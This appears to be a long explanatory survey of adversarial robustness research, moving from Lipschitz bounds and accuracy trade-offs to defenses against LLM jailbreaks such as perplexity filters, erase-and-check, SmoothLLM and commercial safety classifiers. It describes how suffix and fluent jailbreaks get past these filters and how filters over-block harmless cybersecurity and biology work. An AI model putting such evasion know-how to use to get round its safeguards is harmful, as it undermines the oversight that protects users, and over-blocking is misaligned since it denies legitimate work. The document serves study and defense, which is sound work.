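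LipSDP-Network, supposedly the most accurate of the three original versions, was wrong because it also compared pairs of neurons and assumed that the slope limits applied to the differences between them. Pauli, Koch and colleagues disproved this in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) with a two-neuron network that closely imitates a cosine curve. The network's Lipschitz constant is about 1, but LipSDP-Network would certify any positive number, however small, as an upper bound. The other two versions, including the one with a separate weight for each neuron, are still valid.

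### Faster bounds since 2019

Several of the same Penn researchers made LipSDP faster without losing accuracy. In *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) replaced the method's one large matrix constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones. The speedup is greatest for deep networks.

*ECLipsE* (2024) goes through the network layer by layer and solves a small problem at each. Its faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, replaces these problems with a formula, but its Lipschitz bounds are usually looser. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, tried several such formulas and kept the best result. This lowered the bound from 18.79 to 17.32 for a three-layer digit classifier, and from 74.57 to 67.64 for a random network with 100 layers of 100 neurons.

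Other researchers have tried to make the bounds tighter:

- Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, calculate local bounds, which cover only part of the input space and can be much lower than a bound for all inputs.
- *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (2024) uses more of the properties of relu than its slope limits. This tightened the bound for one small network but took 3.6 seconds instead of 0.3.

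By September 2026, a method could also reach LipSDP's best bound with much less memory, according to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* by Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026). They use fast Lipschitz bounds to check whether a machine stays stable when a neural network helps control it. There too, the faster bounds usually give weaker guarantees.

These methods are mainly for networks in which each layer feeds only the next. *ECLipsE* leaves networks with shortcuts between layers, such as today's large language models, to future work.

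Fazlyab and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered the bound on a network's Lipschitz constant, and that accuracy on unmodified digits fell along with the bound as they trained against larger attacks. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) gives one reason why this can happen. The function |x| never has a slope steeper than 1, but a ReLU network needs a higher layer-by-layer bound to represent it. Training that penalizes this bound therefore works against learning the function.

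### The trade-off in linear regression

Better training might avoid some of this loss of accuracy. To find out what no training method can avoid, Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, studied a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The task is to predict a number y from inputs x that follow independent bell curves. The true rule is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights θ₀, plus noise of variance σ². If the model uses weights θ, its average squared error without an attack is

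S = σ² + ‖θ − θ₀‖².

An attacker who can change the input by a total size of ε does the most damage by moving it along θ, which shifts the prediction by ε‖θ‖. The average squared error under attack is then

S + ε²‖θ‖² + 2√(2/π) ε‖θ‖√S.

Smaller weights make the attack less effective but move the model away from the true rule. Suppose there is one input with a true weight of 1, σ is 1 and ε is 0.5. With the true weight, the error is 1 without an attack and 2.05 with one. Halving the weight raises the error without an attack to 1.25 and lowers the error under attack to 1.76, which is almost the lowest possible. More data or computing power can't remove this conflict, because it exists even when the trainer knows the true rule.

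Noise is an important cause of the conflict. If σ is 0, the formulas imply that the true weights are best both with and without an attack, as long as ε is at most √(2/π), or about 0.8. The attack still causes errors, but shrinking the weights would add to them.

Javanmard and colleagues found that adversarial training can even improve ordinary predictions when a model has more weights than training examples. A model with so few examples tends to fit the noise, and adversarial training counteracts this by discouraging large weights. With ten examples per weight, the benefit had almost disappeared, and training against stronger attacks soon increased the ordinary error. As the number of examples per weight grows without limit, adversarial training reaches the best possible trade-off.

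### The trade-off in classification

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, asked the same question about classifiers. In their main example, the inputs in each of two classes form a bell-shaped cloud of the same width, with one centered at μ and the other at −μ. A share π of the inputs belongs to the first class. With the standard deviation set to 1, the classifier with the fewest ordinary errors chooses the first class when

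x·μ > q/2, where q = ln((1 − π)/π).

Under attacks of total size up to ε, where ε is less than ‖μ‖, the best classifier uses the same rule with μ shortened by ε. The attacker can in effect move each of the two clouds ε closer to the other, so the classifier should treat them as if they had already moved.

If the classes are equally common, q is 0 and both rules put the boundary halfway between the clouds. The same classifier is then best at both tasks, so there is no trade-off. Attacks still raise the lowest possible error rate, for example from 16% to 31% in one dimension with μ = 1 and ε = 0.5.

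If one class is rarer, the two rules differ. The table uses the same μ and ε, but only 20% of the inputs belong to the first class. Each classifier chooses that class when x is above the threshold.

| Classifier | Threshold | Errors without attack | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without attack | 0.69 | 11.2% | 20.8% |
| Best under attack | 1.39 | 13.7% | 18.6% |

Accuracy falls by 2.5 percentage points overall, but by much more on the rare class. Without an attack, the first classifier mislabels 38% of the rare inputs, and the second, more robust one mislabels 65%. If the rare class were a disease, the second classifier would miss many more patients.

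With three classes, the most robust classifier may never choose one of them. Dobriban and colleagues give an example in which the middle class contains 30% of the inputs and the outer classes 35% each. The ordinary classifier assigns an interval to the middle class, but an attacker can push inputs across either end. A classifier that never predicts the middle class can then make fewer errors under attack.

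The two-class theorem covers every possible classifier, including deep networks trained on unlimited data. But it applies only to bell-shaped clouds, and photographs of cats and dogs are far more complicated. Class imbalance can't explain all of the lost accuracy in practice. CIFAR-10 has the same number of pictures in every class, yet adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by eight or nine points in the Maryland tests.

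### Limiting the loss of ordinary accuracy

If some trade-off is unavoidable, a developer may want to decide in advance how much ordinary performance to give up. The usual approach is to minimize a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the loss under attack, where a loss measures how wrong a prediction is. But it is hard to know which weights will give the desired balance, and a low sum doesn't guarantee that either loss will be low on new data.

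Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, set a cap c on the ordinary loss instead:

minimize the average of [max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y)], subject to the average of L(f(x), y) ≤ c.

In this formula, L is the loss and δ is any change within the attacker's budget. To enforce the cap, the researchers use duality, which turns a constraint into a weighted penalty. The software raises the weight on ordinary loss when that loss is above c and lowers it when the loss is below c, so nobody has to guess the weight.

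They also use duality to avoid searching for the single worst change to each picture. They proved that training can use random changes instead, if the software draws them from the right distribution. The best distribution gives each change a probability proportional to

max(loss − m, 0),

where m is a cutoff that depends on the picture. For example, suppose four possible changes produce losses of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the cutoff is 2. The software would never choose the first two, and would choose the third 20% of the time and the fourth 80% of the time.

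A real picture can be changed in too many ways to list, so the software explores the possible changes using Langevin Monte Carlo. This method moves toward higher loss, like the usual step-by-step search in adversarial training, but adds random noise to each step. The usual search is the special case without the noise.

On CIFAR-10, the resulting classifier had more than 85% ordinary accuracy and more than 50% accuracy under attack. The seven-step search in Maryland's free-training study reached 87.3% and 45.5%, though with a different network and test. The comparison suggests that better training can recover some of the lost performance. This is consistent with the trade-off theorems, because nobody knows how close either classifier is to the best possible one.

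### Robustness to most changes

Another way to reduce the cost is to ask for less. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, allow the classifier to fail on a small share ρ (rho) of possible changes. They draw changes δ at random from within the budget and count a picture as an error only if

P[f(x + δ) ≠ y] > ρ.

Suppose a classifier mislabels 4 of every 1,000 randomly changed copies of a picture. It fails the usual robustness test, which allows no errors, but passes a test that allows errors on up to 1% of the copies (ρ = 1%).

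The same idea applies to losses. Suppose that of 100 equally likely changes, 95 produce a loss of 0.1, four a loss of 1 and one a loss of 9. The worst loss is 9 and the average is 0.225. At ρ = 1%, the method ignores the worst change and the result is 1. At ρ = 5%, it ignores the worst five and the result is 0.1. Raising ρ to 50% gives the median loss, which equals the average if the losses are spread symmetrically.

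This cutoff is hard to train on directly because it doesn't depend on how large the losses above it are. The software therefore minimizes the average loss among the worst share ρ of the changes, a measure known in finance as conditional value at risk. In the example, this measure is 9 at ρ = 1% and 2.6 at ρ = 5%. At ρ = 100%, it is the ordinary average. The software can estimate the measure from randomly changed copies of each picture without searching for the worst change, so training takes considerably less computation than adversarial training.

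Robey and colleagues tested whether classifiers could withstand 99% of the possible changes to CIFAR-10 pictures, and their method did six percentage points better than any alternative they tried. They also proved that, in the high-dimensional problems they studied, this kind of robustness does not reduce ordinary accuracy. It also requires no more training data than ordinary learning, while full robustness can require arbitrarily more.

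### Attackers look for the exceptions

But an attacker doesn't choose changes at random, so the allowed failures may be exactly the ones the attacker is looking for. In high dimensions, these failures can be extremely rare and still easy to find.

For example, suppose the distance from a CIFAR-10 picture to a flat boundary between two labels is only a tenth of the attacker's budget, measured as total size. The attacker can cross the boundary by moving straight toward it. But a random change is spread across 3,072 pixel values and almost never points in that direction. By the same geometry as in Maryland's work on inevitable adversarial examples, fewer than 1 in 7 million random changes would cross the boundary. The classifier would pass a test at ρ = 1%, or even at one in a million, but would have almost no protection against a deliberate attack.

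This also helps explain why probabilistic robustness can reduce accuracy so little. In the two-cloud example, an attack moves each input directly toward the other class, so the best boundary must shift. With thousands of dimensions, random changes of the same total size barely move inputs in that direction.

Probabilistic robustness makes more sense for natural variation. Nobody chooses the electrical noise in a camera to exploit a classifier's weaknesses, so a failure that occurs once in 7 million pictures may not matter much. Lowering accuracy on ordinary pictures to prevent it could do more harm than good. But the random changes still have to resemble real ones. Rain and motion blur affect neighboring pixels together, so a classifier that withstands independent changes to each pixel may fail in bad weather.

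Randomized smoothing does guard against deliberate attacks, because its guarantee covers the majority vote over many random copies and not a single prediction.

### Giving the attacker a different goal

Researchers often describe adversarial training as a zero-sum game, because the attacker tries to raise the same loss that the trainer tries to lower. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the attacker and the trainer should have different goals.

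The loss is only a surrogate (a stand-in) for the number of mistakes. Software can't easily train on that number, because slightly adjusting the network usually doesn't change it. It uses a smoother measure instead, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. This works well for the trainer, because a low enough loss guarantees a correct answer, but it can mislead the attacker, because a higher loss doesn't guarantee a mistake.

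Suppose a picture of a cat has two possible changes:

| Change | Cat | Dog | Truck | Loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.92 | Cat |
| B | 45% | 55% | 0% | 0.80 | Dog |

An attacker who maximizes the loss chooses A, which the classifier still labels correctly, over B, which it would mislabel. A better attacker could therefore cause more mistakes than we would count on pictures chosen this way.

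In the new formulation, the attacker maximizes the lead of a wrong label over the correct one. A positive lead always means a mistake. The lead is −10 percentage points for A and +10 for B, so the attacker chooses B. The trainer still minimizes the usual smooth loss, but on the pictures that this attacker finds. The attack, which Robey calls BETA in his dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), searches separately for each wrong label, so ten labels require nine searches per picture. It keeps the result with the largest lead.

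The new attack matched the best existing ones and sometimes beat them. Networks trained against it were about as robust as those from standard adversarial training, but they avoided robust overfitting, in which a network keeps improving on attacked training pictures while getting worse on attacked pictures it hasn't seen. Developers would therefore have less need to stop training at the right moment.

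## Can a filter guarantee that a disguised harmful prompt is caught?

Penn's theoretical work shows that training a model to be robust can make it less accurate. A company can instead leave the model unchanged and check each prompt before the model reads it. In 2023, Goldstein's group at Maryland tested simple checks that stopped one automated attack surprisingly well but had no proven guarantee. The same year, Feizi and researchers at Harvard proposed a filter with a certified guarantee. If the filter recognizes a harmful request, it will also catch that request after someone adds a limited number of tokens to it.

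### Maryland's four baseline defenses

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) adapted four defenses from image recognition and tested them against GCG, an automated attack that searches for a 20-token adversarial suffix.

A language model finds GCG's nonsensical suffixes very improbable. The first defense measures this with perplexity, which for a text of n tokens is

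exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ)),

where p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gives to token i after reading the earlier ones. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20.

A long prompt can hide a short suffix from this measure. Suppose a prompt has 30 ordinary tokens with a probability of 1/20 each and ten suffix tokens with a probability of 1/10,000 each. The suffix has a perplexity of 10,000, but the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 95. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested a version that checks the text ten tokens at a time. They set the threshold just high enough to pass every plain request in AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests. The filter therefore screens for gibberish, and the model still has to refuse harmful requests in ordinary English.

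Two other defenses alter the prompt. In one, ChatGPT paraphrases it, which usually keeps the request but loses the suffix. The other splits some tokens into smaller ones, such as "studying" into "study" and "ing", to break up the exact combination of tokens the suffix depends on.

The table shows attack success rates for two small open models, Vicuna and Guanaco. The win rate is a benchmark score for how well a model answers ordinary instructions.

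| Defense | Vicuna | Guanaco | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 96% | None |
| Perplexity, ten-token stretches | 0% | 0% | Flags 9% of prompts (average of five models) |
| Paraphrasing | 5% | 33% | Answer quality falls by about 10% to 15% |
| Splitting tokens | 52% | 52% | Win rate falls by 4 to 7 points |

The perplexity filter stopped every attack on these models, but it also wrongly flagged 9% of prompts, which is far too many for a chatbot. If one prompt in 1,000 contained an attack suffix, about 99% of the flags would be false. Jain and colleagues suggest sending flagged prompts to another defense instead of rejecting them. They also tried an adaptive attack that searched for more probable suffixes. The best version succeeded 52% of the time without a filter, but only 32% of its prompts passed the filter.

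Paraphrasing brought the attack's success rates on both models close to those of harmful requests without a suffix, which were 5% and 31%. Paraphrasing can't be expected to do much better, because a good paraphrase preserves the request. A third model, Alpaca, complied with 95% of plain harmful requests and 88% of the paraphrased attacks. When asked to paraphrase a prompt, ChatGPT sometimes answered it instead. An attacker with full access to the paraphrasing model could make it reproduce an adversarial string.

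Splitting tokens had the side effect of raising Vicuna's compliance with plain harmful requests from 6% to 11%, perhaps because its safety training had included few oddly split words.

The fourth defense, adversarial training, failed. Computing a single suffix can take hours, so the researchers trained on human-written harmful prompts instead. The models still complied with 95% or 96% of the attacked requests, and their win rates on ordinary instructions fell by one to four points. A more aggressive version made the model repeat the same token for almost every prompt.

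Jain and colleagues concluded that filters might work better for text than they had for images, because attacks on text took 100,000 to a million times as much computation. They warned that better search methods could change this. Attacks called AutoDAN, one of which Furong Huang co-wrote, soon got past perplexity filters with natural-looking prompts.

Hu, Wu and colleagues, in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, look for individual adversarial tokens instead of scoring a whole prompt. *Broken-Token* (2025) replaces perplexity with the average number of characters per token, a measure that requires no language model. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that perplexity scores from different models are not comparable.

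### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, begin with an ordinary safety filter, a program that labels a text harmful or safe. A suffix may fool the filter, but the filter can still recognize the request once the suffix is gone. Since nobody knows how long the suffix is, their method tries every length up to a limit d:

1. The filter checks the full prompt.
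2. The software erases the last token and runs the filter again, then erases the last two tokens, and so on up to d.
3. It flags the prompt if the filter flags any of these strings.

As a harmless example, suppose a filter should flag the phrase "the red kite flies home" but misses it when other words follow. An attacker adds "spoon seven cloud". If each word is one token and d is 3, the filter checks four strings:

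| Tokens erased | String | Filter's label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the red kite flies home spoon seven cloud | Safe |
| 1 | the red kite flies home spoon seven | Safe |
| 2 | the red kite flies home spoon | Safe |
| 3 | the red kite flies home | Harmful |

The last string triggers the filter, so the software flags the whole prompt.

If an attacker adds at most d tokens to the end of a request, one of the strings that erase-and-check runs through the filter is the original request. If the filter flags that request on its own, erase-and-check must flag the altered prompt too.

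This makes the certificate unusually easy to compute, because nobody has to run an attack. If a filter detects 92% of a set of plain harmful requests, erase-and-check is guaranteed to detect at least 92% of them after any such addition. If the filter's answers vary at random, the guarantee applies to the average detection rate.

Randomized smoothing would give a weaker guarantee because it relies on a majority vote. In the example, only one string in four triggers the filter, so a vote would let the prompt through. Kumar and colleagues proved that a vote over the same strings can certify at most d/2 added tokens. Erase-and-check can act on a single alarm because it doesn't try to protect safe prompts from attack, and few people would deliberately make a safe prompt look harmful. But acting on one alarm makes accidental false alarms more likely, and the certificate puts no limit on those.

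### How many strings the filter must check

An attacker could also put the extra tokens in the middle of the request. The software then has to erase each block of up to d consecutive tokens in turn. If the attacker can scatter the tokens, it has to erase each possible set of up to d tokens in turn. The table gives the number of checks, including the check of the full prompt, where n is the length of the prompt with the added tokens.

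| Position of added tokens | Growth | n = 8, d = 3 | n = 40, d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | d | 4 | 21 |
| One block anywhere | about n × d | 22 | 611 |
| Scattered | about nᵈ | 93 | about 619 billion |

The proof is the same in all three cases, but the last is practical only for very small d. With a fast filter, Kumar and colleagues needed 0.32 seconds per prompt to cover two scattered tokens and 28 seconds to cover six. Covering one block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds.

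### Results with two filters

Kumar and colleagues tried two filters. One was Llama 2, a general-purpose language model that they asked to label each text. The other was DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained on 400 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 safe prompts, along with shortened versions of the safe ones.

| Filter | Harmful prompts certified | Safe prompts passed, suffixes up to 20 tokens |
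|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 92% of 520 | 97% of 520 |
| DistilBERT | 100% of 120 | 98% of 120 |

DistilBERT was also up to 20 times faster. It detected all 120 requests, but this doesn't prove that it would catch every such request, because a filter that misses 2.5% of them would still have about a 5% chance of detecting all 120.

The results on safe prompts are impressive because each extra check could raise a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of strings and its errors were independent, 21 checks would flag 19% of safe prompts. In practice, strings from the same prompt are similar, so the errors tend to occur together. Training DistilBERT on shortened prompts probably helped too. The researchers also instructed Llama 2 to label unclear or incomplete requests as not harmful.

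### Faster versions without a guarantee

The researchers also tested three shortcuts against GCG suffixes designed to fool DistilBERT. With 20 added tokens, DistilBERT alone missed every harmful request.

- RandEC checks a random sample of the shortened strings. With 30% of them, it detected more than 90% of the attacks in less than 0.03 seconds per prompt.
- GreedyEC repeatedly erases the token whose removal makes the text look most harmful to the filter. After nine rounds, it detected more than 94% in less than 0.06 seconds. It wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of safe prompts.
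- GradEC uses the filter's gradients to choose which tokens to erase. It detected 76% after 100 rounds, in less than 0.4 seconds.

RandEC succeeded even though, for a 20-token suffix, its 30% sample includes the exact original request only 30% of the time. Most of its detections must therefore have come from strings that still contained part of the suffix, so these suffixes stopped working after losing some of their tokens. An attacker might find suffixes that still work after losing tokens. The suffixes in this test targeted only the filter, so an adaptive attack on RandEC or GreedyEC could lower their detection rates.

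### Where the guarantee stops

Erase-and-check inherits every error of its filter. The certificate does not cover the 8% of harmful requests that Llama 2 missed without any attack, and an attacker can look for such requests.

AdvBench probably makes those errors look rarer than they would be in practice. Its requests are 8 to 33 tokens long and usually name the crime directly. The safe prompts, written by ChatGPT, cover subjects such as solar energy and the life of Marie Curie. Neither set has many hard cases, such as a nurse asking what dose of a drug is lethal. The 98% pass rate is therefore weak evidence of how often the filter would obstruct work at a hospital or a computer security company.

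The certificate also covers only up to d added tokens. If the attacker changes a word of the request, erasing tokens can't restore the original, so whether the software flags the reworded request depends on the filter alone. Kumar and colleagues leave such changes to future work.

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested this weakness on six open models with 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, such as role-play scenarios. The average attack success rate was 13.3% without a defense and 13.2% with erase-and-check, whether it erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. A perplexity filter detected none of the prompts at any of five thresholds. These results are consistent with the theorem, because the prompts contain no separate block of added tokens to erase.

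The averages depend almost entirely on two models, since the other four refused every prompt even without a defense. The measurements are also noisy. Jailbreaks against Phi-4, one of the two models, succeeded 24% of the time without a defense and 11% with the perplexity filter, even though the filter had flagged nothing. The audit is good evidence that these two defenses miss fluent jailbreaks, but it doesn't show that small differences between defenses are real.

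### Commercial filters in 2025 and 2026

Most current filters are language models trained to recognize harmful content, so they can detect a fluent harmful request that a perplexity filter would let through. Meta's open filter Llama Guard 4, for example, classifies a user's text and image together as safe or unsafe. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) reports that this filter has 12 billion parameters and must run in full for each request, which adds considerable computation.

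Anthropic's filters also monitor the model's answers. This helps against disguised prompts because a dangerous answer may be recognizable even when the request is not. The company's first published system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations and required 23.7% more computation.

Its successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), evaluates each answer together with the prompt, which makes coded language easier to recognize. To save compute, it screens all conversations with a very light test of the model's internal activity and sends only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more compute. The system flagged one conversation in 2,000 in real traffic. Jain and colleagues' perplexity filter flagged one ordinary prompt in 11, but Anthropic's system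 screens only for a narrow range of subjects, such as chemical and biological weapons.

In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that drew answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is much stronger evidence than a test against one automated attack. However, experts outside the main testing program had broken an earlier version with considerable effort and automated tools, and Cunningham and colleagues write that "no defenses are perfectly robust".

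OpenAI also uses several layers. According to the security company NeuralTrust's summary of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a fast classifier looks for sensitive topics, and then a model reasons about the flagged conversations. For two of the three GPT-5.6 models, other classifiers monitor the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while the system checks it.

Refusal rates are harder to keep low when harmful and legitimate requests look alike. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company blocks many cybersecurity requests that are probably harmless so that a slightly successful jailbreak gains the attacker little. After Amazon researchers got past the filter, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

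Fable 5 originally blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. In August 2026, a new classifier cut these transfers by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug research.

Production filters of this kind have no certificates. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, note that the safety claims made for these filters rest entirely on tests by people trying to break them. A company could add erase-and-check to its filter, but covering one block of up to 20 tokens anywhere in a 1,000-token prompt would take almost 20,000 checks, and the company would still have no guarantee against rewording.

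Kezins and colleagues tried to certify meaning instead of tokens. A classifier converts each prompt into a list of numbers before classifying it, and they drew boxes around the lists for known toxic prompts. They calculated the lowest harm score anywhere in each box. For all three classifiers they trained, every set of boxes included points that the classifier would label safe. This rules out a certificate for those boxes, but it doesn't prove that anyone can write a prompt that lands on such a point. The boxes also described harm poorly for the largest classifier, where a single box contained only 23% of new toxic prompts.

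A more general obstacle may be that a filter has to use less compute than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that for some language models, no efficient filter can detect every harmful prompt. According to the paper, the model in its proof may behave in contrived ways, so the theorem doesn't show that filters for ordinary chatbots must fail. The theorem also concerns filters that check only the prompt, while the newer commercial systems also check the model's answers and internal activity.

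## How does Penn's SmoothLLM defend against jailbreaks, and what does its guarantee cover?

Perplexity filters and erase-and-check examine a prompt before the model answers it, while SmoothLLM has the model answer several slightly altered copies of the prompt and compares the answers. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SMOOTHLLM*, based the defense on the fragility of the adversarial suffixes found by GCG, an automated attack. Randomly changing about 10% of a suffix's characters could bring the attack success rate (ASR) below 1%. Ordinary requests are less fragile because a model can usually still read a sentence with a few typing errors.

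### Voting on damaged copies

The method has five steps:

1. The software makes N copies of the prompt, often ten.
2. It randomly changes q% of the characters in each copy. It damages the whole prompt because it doesn't know whether there is a suffix or where one would begin.
3. The model answers every copy.
4. A judge labels each answer as a jailbreak or not.
5. If more than half of the answers are jailbreaks, the software returns one of those. Otherwise, it returns one of the others.

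Robey and colleagues tested three kinds of damage. At q = 10%, each changes two characters of this 23-character example:

| Damage | Result |
|---|---|
| None | the red kite flies home |
| Insert | theX red kite fl9ies home |
| Swap | the rXd kite fl9es home |
| Patch (neighboring characters) | the red kX9e flies home |

For the GCG attacks, the judge was a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". Any answer without one of these phrases counted as a jailbreak, even a helpful answer to a harmless question. The vote therefore measures whether the model usually refuses damaged versions of the prompt. The method needs several copies because this judge can't reliably recognize harmful content. With a judge that could, a company could check the answer to the original prompt and block it if it was harmful.

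### The certificate

Robey and colleagues call a suffix k-unstable if the jailbreak fails exactly when k or more of the suffix's characters change. Suppose a prompt has m characters, of which m_S belong to the suffix, and the software swaps M of them. The probability that i of the swaps fall in the suffix is

C(m_S, i) × C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. (The original paper prints M instead of m_S in the first term, which is a mistake.) Adding up these probabilities for every i from k upward gives α, the probability that one damaged copy gets a safe answer. A small correction covers swaps that happen to pick the same character again.

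The software damages each copy independently, so the number of safe answers follows a binomial distribution. A tie counts as safe, and the defense succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N − t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

| α | 1 copy | 2 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% | 96% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 84% | 83% | 87% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 64% | 37% | 24% |

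Adding many copies helps only if most of them get safe answers. At α = 0.4, going from ten copies to twenty makes the defense worse. Two copies do surprisingly well because a tie counts as safe, so the attack has to succeed on both.

The share of characters changed in each copy, q, matters more than the number of copies. The attacked prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, including a suffix of about 96. If k is 8 and q is 10%, SmoothLLM changes 16 characters per copy, about nine of them in the suffix. This gives an α of about 0.79, and a vote over ten copies stops the attack 99.3% of the time. At q = 5%, SmoothLLM changes only eight characters, all of which would have to fall in the suffix to reach k. α is then below 1%, and the vote almost never stops the attack.

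This guarantee is weaker than the certificates for images, which cover every change up to a measurable size. Its limit is k, which depends on how the model reacts to a particular suffix. A defender can't determine k from a prompt, and an attacker can search for suffixes with a higher k. Robey and colleagues call k-instability a simplifying assumption and support it with experiments, not a proof. Robey's dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, still relies on this assumption. The proof also doesn't account for any effect of damaging the request itself.

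### Tests on suffixes and fluent prompts

Without a defense, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 52% of requests to Llama 2. With swaps and more than six copies, SmoothLLM brought both rates below 1%. With two copies, which takes one extra query, the rates fell to 13.9% and 3.1% at q = 10%. Patches were less effective, with attack success rates of 39.8% and 11.0%, probably because a block of neighboring characters can miss the suffix entirely.

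SmoothLLM took about four seconds per prompt when it used ten copies, while the GCG attack needed 90 minutes to two hours to find one suffix.

The headline results use whichever N and q worked best in a search over many combinations, so they are somewhat optimistic. Robey and colleagues also ran a comparison with fixed settings, N = 10 and q = 5%, which included PAIR, the automated attack that writes jailbreaks in ordinary language. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs).

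| Attack and model | No defense | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, Vicuna | 58% | 1% | 1% |
| GCG, GPT-3.5 | 34% | 1% | 1% |
| PAIR, Vicuna | 82% | 81% | 47% |
| PAIR, GPT-3.5 | 76% | 15% | 12% |
| PAIR, GPT-4 | 50% | 43% | 25% |

SmoothLLM did no better against GCG than a perplexity filter, which needs no extra answers from the model. It did better than the filter against PAIR, roughly halving the attack success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, though a rate of 47% is still very high for a defended model. The certificate doesn't explain this improvement, because PAIR's prompts have no separate suffix.

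The results can depend heavily on the settings. For PAIR on GPT-3.5, the paper's headline figure is a 29-fold reduction, while the fixed settings gave about a sixfold one. The 2024 revision described SmoothLLM as the state of the art against four attacks, but the abstract of the 2025 journal version claims only "improved robustness" against them.

### The cost to ordinary answers

Damaging a prompt also makes it harder for the model to answer well. On PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, with q = 5% and N = 20, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with patches and to 64.3% with swaps, which protected better in the two-copy test. Vicuna's accuracy fell from 77.4% to 71.9% with patches and to 66.1% with swaps.

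On a second test, OpenBookQA, the defense lowered Llama 2's score from 33.8% to about 25%, which is what guessing would achieve on its four-choice questions. Robey and colleagues describe the defended and undefended scores on this test as particularly close, but Llama 2 showed little ability on it even without the defense, and the defense removed most of that ability.

These losses occurred at q = 5%, which gives almost no guarantee in the example with k = 8. Raising q strengthens the guarantee but makes the answers worse, and eventually the model can't understand the prompt. At q = 20%, the model sometimes replied that the text was a series of unrelated words and symbols. The phrase list counted such replies as jailbreaks, so with few copies the measured ASR could rise as q increased.

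A variant of the method is meant to avoid the loss by using the damaged copies only for the vote and answering the original prompt. It matched the undefended model on a test of instruction following, and its attack success rates were similar to the standard version's. However, the paper says the variant answers the original prompt when the vote finds the copies safe, which would return the jailbroken answer for a typical suffix attack. The reported attack success rates are too low for this rule, so the paper probably states the condition backward.

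### Attacks designed for SmoothLLM

GCG uses gradients to choose its suffixes, but SmoothLLM's random changes and majority vote have no useful gradient. To test an adaptive attack, Robey and colleagues built a substitute for SmoothLLM that alters tokens instead of characters, attacked it, and tried the resulting suffixes on SmoothLLM. They were no more successful than ordinary GCG suffixes. This is fairly weak evidence of robustness, because the suffixes were not optimized against SmoothLLM itself.

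Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran a stronger test in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*. Their attack doesn't need gradients and searches for suffixes that work on the complete defended system. On 50 harmful requests, it reduced the refusal rate to between 0% and 2% for every defense without randomness, including a perplexity filter. With SmoothLLM, the models still refused 62% to 68% of the time.

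SmoothLLM was much harder to break than the defenses without randomness, but the attack still succeeded on about a third of requests. Two other randomized defenses, which hide or replace random tokens, did better, with refusal rates of 80% to 88%. Chen and colleagues argue that such results overstate the robustness of randomized defenses, because randomness can make a successful suffix harder to find without making it less likely to exist. They therefore treat SmoothLLM's refusal rate of 62% to 68% as a loose upper limit on its true robustness. However, their judge also looked for refusal phrases, so it may have counted some confused or useless answers as successful attacks.

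### Allowing some damaged suffixes to work

If suffixes were really k-unstable, the ASR would drop to zero once k characters had changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna and found a gradual decline that leveled off above zero. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2, with swaps, the ASR after i changes was approximately

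0.292 e^(−0.376 i) + 0.013.

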